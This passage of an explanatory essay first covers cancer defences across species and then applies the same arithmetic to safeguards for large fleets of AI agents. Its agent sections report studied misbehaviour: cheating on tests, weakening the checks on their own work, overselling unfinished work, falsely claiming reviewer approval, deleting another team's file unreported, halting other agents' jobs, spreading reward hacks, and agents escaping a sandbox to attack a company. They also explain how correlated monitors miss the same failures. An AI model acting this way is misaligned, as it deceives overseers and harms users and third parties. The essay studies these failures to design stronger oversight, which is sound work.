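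At the same body mass, species whose lineages had undergone more total body-size change had fewer malignancies. The fitted exponent was −0.811 (95% interval −1.463 to −0.213), so a species with twice the total change would have 43% fewer. Accounting for this history also made the rise in cancer with body mass about a quarter steeper. Butler and colleagues concluded that lineages whose body size increased quickly also evolved better control over cell growth. They found no such effect in amphibians and reptiles.

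The estimated effect is small compared with the protection large animals need. It lowers expected malignancy by 56% in the Asian elephant and by 12% in a fruit bat 30,000 times smaller. The multistage formula with six hits implies that an African elephant is about 1.3 million times better protected than a hyrax. Nearly all of that protection is unrelated to the differences Butler and colleagues measured.

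Compton and colleagues object that the speed of size change is not the same as the amount. This objection is weaker than their others, because Butler and colleagues added up the change over each species' whole history. Compton and colleagues also argue that defences could lag behind a fast increase in size, as may have happened in large dog breeds. That would predict more cancer, not less, in species with a large total change in size. Such a lag may still occur in particular lineages, but it does not seem to be the rule in birds and mammals.

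Their most serious objection is that the measure ignores whether a lineage grew or shrank. A lineage that shrank quickly also gets a high total, and its small descendants may have little cancer because they inherited the defences of larger ancestors. Vazquez and Lynch found such rapid shrinking in extinct dwarf elephants, which became about 37 times lighter than their ancestors. Lynch describes Butler and colleagues' result as being about species that rapidly became large, but the analysis cannot separate these from species that rapidly became small. A test that counted increases and decreases separately would be more informative.

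### What stronger defences cost

If defences had no drawbacks, small animals would gain nothing by losing them, and every species might be as well protected as an elephant. Experiments on mice show that p53, at least, can be harmful. Sulak and colleagues describe mice that make too much of a shortened form of p53. These mice resist cancer but grow slowly, stay small, age early and die young. Both sexes stop reproducing early, and the males lose their sperm-producing cells. In other mice, too much p53 shrinks organs or leaves the kidneys small. Activating p53 without DNA damage is generally lethal in laboratory animals.

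But mice with one or two extra complete TP53 genes under normal control showed no such harms. Mice with only about 30% of the usual amount of MDM2, the protein that limits p53 activity, also resisted tumours and aged normally. Sulak and colleagues infer that harms begin above two or three extra copies and are smaller when the cell can still control p53. The exact threshold is uncertain because researchers engineered these mice in different ways.

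Elephants may have avoided most of the harm from extra TP53 copies because their first retrogene was already shortened and probably silent when it began to multiply. The copies could then build up safely until one gained a promoter.

A defence that seems harmless in a laboratory could still be a net disadvantage in the wild. Most wild mice die of other causes before they are old enough to get cancer, so they gain almost nothing from stronger defences. Selection would therefore remove a defence that even slightly reduced their number of offspring. Surveys find more cancer in mammals with larger litters and in birds with larger clutches. A trade-off between reproduction and defence would predict this pattern, but other differences between species could also explain it.

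### Birds and their dinosaur ancestors

Birds are the best-known example of a lineage that shrank. In *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, Erten, Tollis and Kokko modelled how cancer defences would evolve in a dinosaur lineage that shrank from 221 kg to 0.8 kg between 240 and 163 million years ago and then stayed that size.

In the model, defence is a number d between 0 and 1 that slows the arrival of hits, and cancer needs three hits. A defence of 0.5 halves the rate. The number of offspring an animal has over its life is proportional to

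L(d) × (1 − d^(1/c))

where L(d) is the expected lifespan and c sets the cost. At the highest cost they modelled, halving the rate of hits reduces the number of offspring per year by 42%. If c is 0.1, the same defence costs only 0.1%. Mutations change d at random, more often weakening it than strengthening it, and each one spreads or disappears depending on selection and chance.

What happens to the surplus defences depends on two things:

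- **Cost.** If defences are nearly free, selection hardly acts against them and shrinking makes little difference. If they are costly, selection favours weaker ones.
- **Mutation rate.** If mutations that affect defences are common, costly defences decay as the animals shrink. If they are very rare, the dinosaur's defences persist for the whole simulation, even when they are harmful.

When mutations are barely common enough to have an effect, a few large ones can push defences below the best level for the animal's size. In the model, birds that keep surplus defences live longer and get less cancer, but they have fewer offspring than birds with weaker defences.

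Flight affects which cancer defences are worth keeping. In the model, the 221 kg dinosaur would live about 19 years on average and a flightless 0.8 kg animal about six, if neither got cancer. Erten and colleagues assume that flight cuts the rate of death from other causes to a third, so the small animal would live about 17 years if it could fly. A flying bird therefore has nearly as much time to get cancer as its dinosaur ancestor had.

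The bird also has about 276 times fewer cells than the dinosaur, so it should still need less protection. But if hits arrive faster in animals with a faster metabolism, they arrive about 5.4 times as fast in the bird. If cancer takes three hits, this raises the risk per cell about 157-fold, which offsets more than half of the benefit of having fewer cells on a logarithmic scale. When the model includes both flight and this metabolic effect, the best level of defence for the bird is close to the dinosaur's, and keeping the old defences does birds almost no harm.

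The metabolic effect is doubtful, because large dogs do not seem to benefit from their slower metabolism. Without that effect, Erten and colleagues expect dinosaur defences that reduce fitness in other ways to decay at realistic mutation rates. But they point out that only a small share of mutations affect cancer defences, and that a gene may be hard to lose if it is also essential for something else. Birds get less cancer than mammals, which fits either defences inherited from dinosaurs or defences that evolved after birds began to fly. Nobody has yet identified a defence in living birds that came from dinosaurs.

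If birds did inherit such defences, the same genes would have evolved in response to the large size of dinosaurs and later allowed small birds to live long lives with a fast metabolism.

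## Whether safeguards must strengthen as AI agents multiply

Natural selection can strengthen a lineage's defences against cancer as its animals evolve larger bodies. No similar process strengthens a company's safeguards when it goes from ten AI agents to ten thousand, so if they need to be stronger, someone has to strengthen them deliberately.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between Peto's paradox and AI agents, so the argument is an inference from the arithmetic they share. The forum post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* raises a similar worry. It describes a hypothetical company that releases an AI system because it behaves as intended 99.999% of the time, a higher rate than many commercial services guarantee.

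### The chance of at least one failure

Call each task that an agent carries out a run, and let p be the chance that a run ends in a harmful failure. If runs fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for a cancer that needs only one event, with runs in place of cells. To keep the chance of any failure at 1%, p must be about 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 runs and about 1 in 100 million for a million runs. The imagined system, which misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, just meets the 1% standard at 1,000 runs but has a 63% chance of at least one failure at 100,000 runs.

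*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to chatbots. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, gives one harmful answer a day on average.

They also sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, such as asking for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare errors could inflate the 74%. But the safest model reached only 18%, so judging errors explain little of the 74% if they are about equally common for every model.

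Real agents do many different tasks, and some are much more likely to go wrong than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving each query its own probability of a bad output. When these probabilities are small, the overall risk depends only on their sum, so the simple formula still works if p is their average.

The average is hard to measure because a few dangerous tasks can account for most of it. If one task in 10,000 has a 10% chance of failure and the rest have none, the average is 1 in 100,000, and a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of showing any failure. Even if every task were equally risky, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues try to avoid such large tests by measuring how quickly the worst cases get worse as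 the sample grows, then extrapolating. When they forecast the risk over 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

### How often agents misbehave

In tests, current agents fail far more often than 1 time in 100,000. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts that fool the scoring or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

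The table shows the measured rates for five models and what they would imply for larger numbers of independent runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs | Expected cheats in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% | 80 |
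| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 628 |

Even GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, would have to cheat about 800 times less often to have only a 1% chance of cheating at least once in 1,000 runs.

These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, because a test of cheating needs tasks in which cheating is possible, and most ordinary work may offer less incentive to cheat. The estimates are also rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Many cheats do no serious harm.

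Records of real work give lower rates, though they vary a lot. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Of the about 4,990 sessions that came from a public dataset, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling, such as calling unfinished work complete. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Measured rates for the same kind of agent can therefore differ by a factor of almost 20 or more, depending on who uses it and for what.

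The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully auditors look. One audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37% of the runs that passed. Strict instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. This cut of about fourfold would offset only a fourfold increase in the number of agents.

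### Harms that need one lapse or several

The rule that p must fall in proportion to N applies to harm that a single agent can do with a single lapse, such as deleting a file that nobody has backed up. Other harms require several lapses, like the hits in the multistage formula. For example, a dangerous change to a program may cause damage only if an agent writes it, an automated check misses it and a human reviewer approves it. If each of k steps fails independently with probability q, all of them fail in a given run with probability q^k, and the expected number of harms in N runs is Nq^k.

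The last row of the table covers a different case, in which any two agents can cause the harm together, even if they were doing unrelated tasks. The figures are the failure rates that keep the chance of harm at 1%.

| What causes the harm | Allowed failure rate, 1,000 runs | Allowed failure rate, 1 million runs | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lapse | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 1,000-fold |
| Two lapses in the same run | 0.32% | 0.01% | 32-fold |
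| Three lapses in the same run | 2.2% | 0.22% | 10-fold |
| Lapses in any two runs | 0.015% | 0.000015% | 1,000-fold |

If a failure requires several lapses in the same run, a thousandfold increase in runs requires much less than a thousandfold improvement at each step, just as a larger body needs only a modest cut in mutation rate if cancer takes six hits. Requiring two lapses helps much less if they can occur in different runs. The allowed lapse rate is then about 15 times higher than if one lapse were enough, but it must still fall by the same factor as the number of runs rises. Similarly, cancer would be far more common if hits in different cells could combine.

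An operator can also add a safeguard instead of improving the existing ones, which is equivalent to requiring an extra hit before a cell becomes cancerous. If agents lapse in 0.8% of runs and a monitor misses 1% of lapses, the chance of harm over 1,000 runs is about 8%. A second monitor that independently misses 1% of lapses would reduce this to about 0.08%.

The calculation fails if one lapse makes the next more likely, as when a mutation disables DNA repair. The monitor evasion that Zhang found is such a lapse, because the agents weakened the checks meant to catch their mistakes. In some sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The steps can also fail together from a shared cause, which is more likely when the agent and its monitor are copies of one model.

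### Do agents fail more often in groups?

So far we have assumed that p does not depend on the number of agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this assumption by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

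The teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. The ranking changed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, therefore predicts poorly how it will behave in another kind of team.

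Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though extra agents should make a check more likely. If each agent independently tested the program half the time, at least one agent in a team of nine would test it 99.8% of the time. The agents in teams must have become much less likely to check.

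Across all five models, the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. But the model that read the transcripts had access to each program's score, which could have influenced what it recorded. The link was also much weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

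Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable fix was to give one coder responsibility for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The experiment used only Claude models. It also compared only two sizes, one agent and nine, so it cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of dividing up the work.

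Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, varied the size of the group. They studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders or bookings. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In the computing task, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12% and the coordinator 32%.

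As the teams in this task grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and the average number of active agents per team fell from 2.6 to 1.6. The share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, which may account for part of these drops.

Lower participation might reduce harm from reckless actions, since an idle agent cannot delete anyone's files, but it increases harm from neglect. In the clinic, some agents stopped responding altogether, and at least 63 urgent patients who called back got no answer. None of them had an appointment by their deadline.

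Sharing a resource also gives agents new ways to harm each other. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, although these sessions usually had better overall results. Opus 5 agents never did this. A team of 4 has 6 pairs of agents and a team of 16 has 120, so if every pair were equally likely to conflict, the larger team would have 20 times as many conflicts.

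Most of these failures had a remedy, but the remedy differed by setting. A lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget. In the group orders, blocking an agent from checking out until it had read its messages worked better. Paliskara and colleagues measured poor results for users rather than dangerous behaviour, so their study is only indirect evidence about safety.

Bad behaviour can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them, with 34% cheating in that case. If each cheating agent passed the habit to 44% of its neighbours, it would need only three neighbours that had not yet cheated, on average, for cheating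 to keep spreading.

A cheat that spreads from one AI agent to others resembles a mutated cell that multiplies into a patch. Spreading can turn one failure into many, though it does not change the chance that a first agent cheats. Hiding a rejected cheat from other agents may therefore matter as much as catching it.

### When a growing number of failures is acceptable

A tumour can kill an animal, so it makes sense to ask whether an animal gets any cancer at all. Most agent failures are less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about bad incidents. If 3.4% of failures were severe, an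 operator could keep the chance of a severe one at 1% over 1,000 runs with a total failure rate of about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100,000 if every failure counted. The failure rate would still have to fall as the number of runs grew to keep the chance at 1%.

For small harms, the total matters more than the first failure. If agents do ten times as much work and make ten times as many minor mistakes, the benefits grow as much as the harm. Similarly, a hospital that treats ten times as many patients will make about ten times as many mistakes, but we wouldn't expect each doctor to be ten times more careful.

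Growing benefits are less reassuring if one failure could end the operation. If each run has the same probability p of such a failure, the first one happens after 1/p runs on average. An operator with ten times as many agents gains benefits ten times faster but reaches the failure ten times sooner, so the total benefit before the failure is the same. For these harms, p needs to fall as agents multiply, unless something else stops a failure from becoming a disaster.

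Operators can contain AI agents by keeping backups, restricting what each agent can reach, and requiring approval for irreversible actions. A harm that needed only the agent to fail then needs the containment to fail too. The walls of a colon crypt protect the body in a similar way by confining mutated cells.

But containment can fail too, and more agents mean more attempts to get past it. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Barriers that stop one agent may be much weaker against 1,200 that can share what they find.

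## Why identical AI copies can fail together

The chance that at least one of many agents will fail is easy to calculate if they fail independently. This is a fair assumption for cells, because most cancer mutations arise in one cell at a time, and a copying error in one colon crypt doesn't affect the crypt beside it. Even tobacco smoke, which raises the mutation rate across a whole lung, damages different genes in different cells.

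Agents that run on the same AI model have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and often the same instructions. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who explained that its servers all load the same unchanging model file. A weakness in one copy is therefore present in every copy, and a single cause can make many of them fail together more often than chance predicts, which is called correlated failure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages.

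### One failure or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that share some or all of their failures.

| | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.1% |
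| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it concentrates them into rare, large events. If 1,000 copies fail independently, the chance of even ten failing at once is about one in 9 million. If all the copies share a tenth of their failures, the chance of seeing at least one failure hardly changes, so an operator who watches only for single failures would not notice the new risk of losing all 1,000 copies at once.

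If one failure is enough to cause disaster, as one cancer can be, perfectly correlated copies are safer than independent ones. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure stays at 0.1% however many copies there are, so safeguards would not need to get stronger as copies are added. Correlation is worse when many simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time. For example, if each copy handles payments for a different shop, one failure affects only that shop, but 1,000 at once could stop trade in a city.

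Real copies are never perfectly correlated, because they do different tasks, and a shared flaw causes harm only when a copy meets a situation that triggers it. If one task in a million triggers the flaw, ten copies that each do 1,000 tasks have a 1% chance of meeting the trigger, and 1,000 copies have a 63% chance. More copies therefore still raise the risk. An attacker who finds the trigger can also present it to every copy.

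An inherited fault in TP53 is a useful comparison for identical AI copies because it weakens the same defence in every cell of the body. Each cell line must still acquire other changes independently before it becomes cancerous, which is why people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome can get several separate cancers.

Many flaws in an AI model probably work like an inherited TP53 fault. For example, a tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages harms nobody until a copy of the model reads such a page. But a TP53 fault affects one person or family, while a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who uses it.

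### Checks that miss the same cases

Correlated errors do the most damage to layered checks. Suppose three checkers each miss a dangerous action once in 1,000 cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action once in a billion cases. If a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three, they all miss the same action at least once in 10,000 cases, or at least 100,000 times as often.

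Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause. If each of k components fails with probability p, they all fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

Adding components shrinks only the term raised to the power k, so the risk can't fall below βp. The table assumes each checker misses one case in 1,000.

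| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers all miss | Three checkers all miss | Ten checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10^30 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With 10% shared, the third checker adds almost nothing, and reducing the shared part is worth far more than adding a fourth.

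Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures and dates the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 US reactor safety study. PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model* calls the model the most basic one available because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every component. Real causes may defeat only two of three checkers, so the model can overstate the risk.

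The multistage formula is just as sensitive to a common cause, because it treats the hits as independent and multiplies their probabilities. In the colon model, if one event could cause all six hits and struck only one cell line in a billion, it would raise a person's risk from 2.5% to about 13%.

### Programs by different people

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

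Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

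Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes without contact with each other. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one program failed to handle one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places.

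Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Their original paper covered one small program, and they concluded only that voting may help less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one AI model have much in common, so they can fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 6,000 tasks in which one copy of Mistral Small (24 billion weights) passed its work to another copy. The study used fixed rules, rather than another AI model, to determine whether each copy had failed. The first copy failed on 39% of tasks and the second on 37%. If these failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 15% of tasks,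 but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 90%.

Some of that overlap could come from the second copy building on the first one's errors. But in another arrangement, the copies never saw each other's output, and both still failed on about 83% of the tasks that either failed.

Under the beta-factor model, the results from the handoff imply that about 95% of the copies' failures had a common cause. For agents that lapse in 0.8% of runs, adding a second, independent monitor cut the chance of harm over 1,000 runs from about 8% to 0.08%. If the two monitors shared 95% of their misses, the chance of harm would fall only to 7.3%.

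The 95% figure may be too high for rare failures. These agents failed on more than a third of the tasks, and many tasks may have been too hard for a model of that size. This caveat matters less to an operator than to a researcher, because a checker that tends to fail on the same cases is little use whatever the reason.

Voting among copies has the same weakness. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports error correlations close to 1 between repeated samples from one model, which makes them nearly clones. Even a weak correlation limits a large committee. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth as

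n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between voters. If γ is 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Different models are less alike than copies, but they still share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so more agreement than random choice would produce is to be expected. But a tempting wrong answer is also a common cause of failure, and it would defeat a majority vote as surely as any other shared error.

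Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen AI model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with every firm.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. That is about 2.5 times the number predicted from correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise measurements can underestimate how often a whole group fails. No vote among these models could score above 94.8% on the test. Seventeen problems is a small count, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, but the study found a similar excess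 for programming tasks.

Some evidence of correlation is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Sensible forecasters would all miss the same surprising events, so much of this correlation could occur without shared training.

Using more capable models does not solve the problem, and may make their errors more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for their company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two capable models from different companies had more correlated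 errors than two weaker models from one company. Capable models make fewer errors overall, so they may still fail together less often, but asking a second model brings less benefit.

Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges of each other's work. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. After they controlled for the models' accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice test and the Qwen model 41%. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may therefore be more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

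Most of these studies used test questions or short artificial tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents that share a model or tools may fail together, but says the evidence from deployed systems is limited.

### Making the checks less alike

Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second copy of Mistral Small with another model, the link between the two agents' failures weakened significantly in all three arrangements. Replacements from another company were not reliably better than replacements from the same company. Even with models from two companies, the shared part of failures in the handoff was about 88% under the beta-factor model, compared with 95% for copies.

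To avoid shared failures, operators might do better to measure how differently two models behave than to check who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by how well a file compressor could use one model's text to shorten another's. Separate tests measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing models that write differently could roughly halve their agreement on wrong answers beyond chance, but not remove it.

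Changing only the prompt is easier, but probably achieves less. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a single model in which new prompts and more random sampling did not fix the lack of variety in its output. Giving agents separate sources of information may matter more. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that agents relying on the same faulty search index or tool can fail together however much they debate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that firms using a shared model to make decisions need more data to reduce the chance that every decision is wrong, because rerunning the same algorithm on the same data helps little.

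Using a more diverse group of models can reduce accuracy if the added models are worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found a similar limit with three models that read chemical hazard statements from web pages. On the harder pages, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the others failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70, and the majority vote failed once. Voting protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best. Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that the voting software can fail, and that adding agents does not remove that risk.

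A weak model does less damage as a monitor than as a voter if any one monitor can stop an action. If two copies of a strong monitor each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 and share 90% of their misses, about 9 in 10,000 dangerous actions get past both. Replacing one copy with a different, weaker model that misses one in 100 but catches half of the actions the strong one misses lowers this to about 5 in 10,000. The change would probably also cause more false alarms.

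Independently written software also used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much to write as one, and that AI has made this cheap enough for people to try it again. But if the same model writes every version, they may all contain its habitual mistakes. Checks that do not depend on a language model, such as denying an agent permission to delete files, avoid this problem.

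### One fix for every copy

Identical AI copies are easier to repair and test than cells. A company can correct a model once and load the new version on all its servers, but nobody can repair an inherited TP53 fault in every cell of a person's body. The results of 300,000 test runs on one copy also apply to every other copy that does the same kind of work, whereas the mutations in one crypt are a poor guide to those in the next.

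How many failures an operator can prevent depends on their timing. If copies meet a trigger one at a time, the first failure is a warning, and an operator who acts quickly may prevent most of the others. If a faulty update to a shared tool makes every copy fail at once, there is no time to act.

The warning can also be hard to recognise. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, when all the agents make the same mistake, they reach the same conclusion with high confidence, which looks like genuine agreement to the person in charge. An operator who waits for the agents to disagree would miss the failure.

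A fix can also introduce a new fault into every copy. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few copies first. If they update only 10 of 1,000 copies, a flaw that appears quickly can affect at most those 10. But if only one task in a million triggers the flaw, the 10 copies could do 10,000 tasks between them and have only a 1% chance of triggering it, so it would probably reach all 1,000 copies before anyone noticed.
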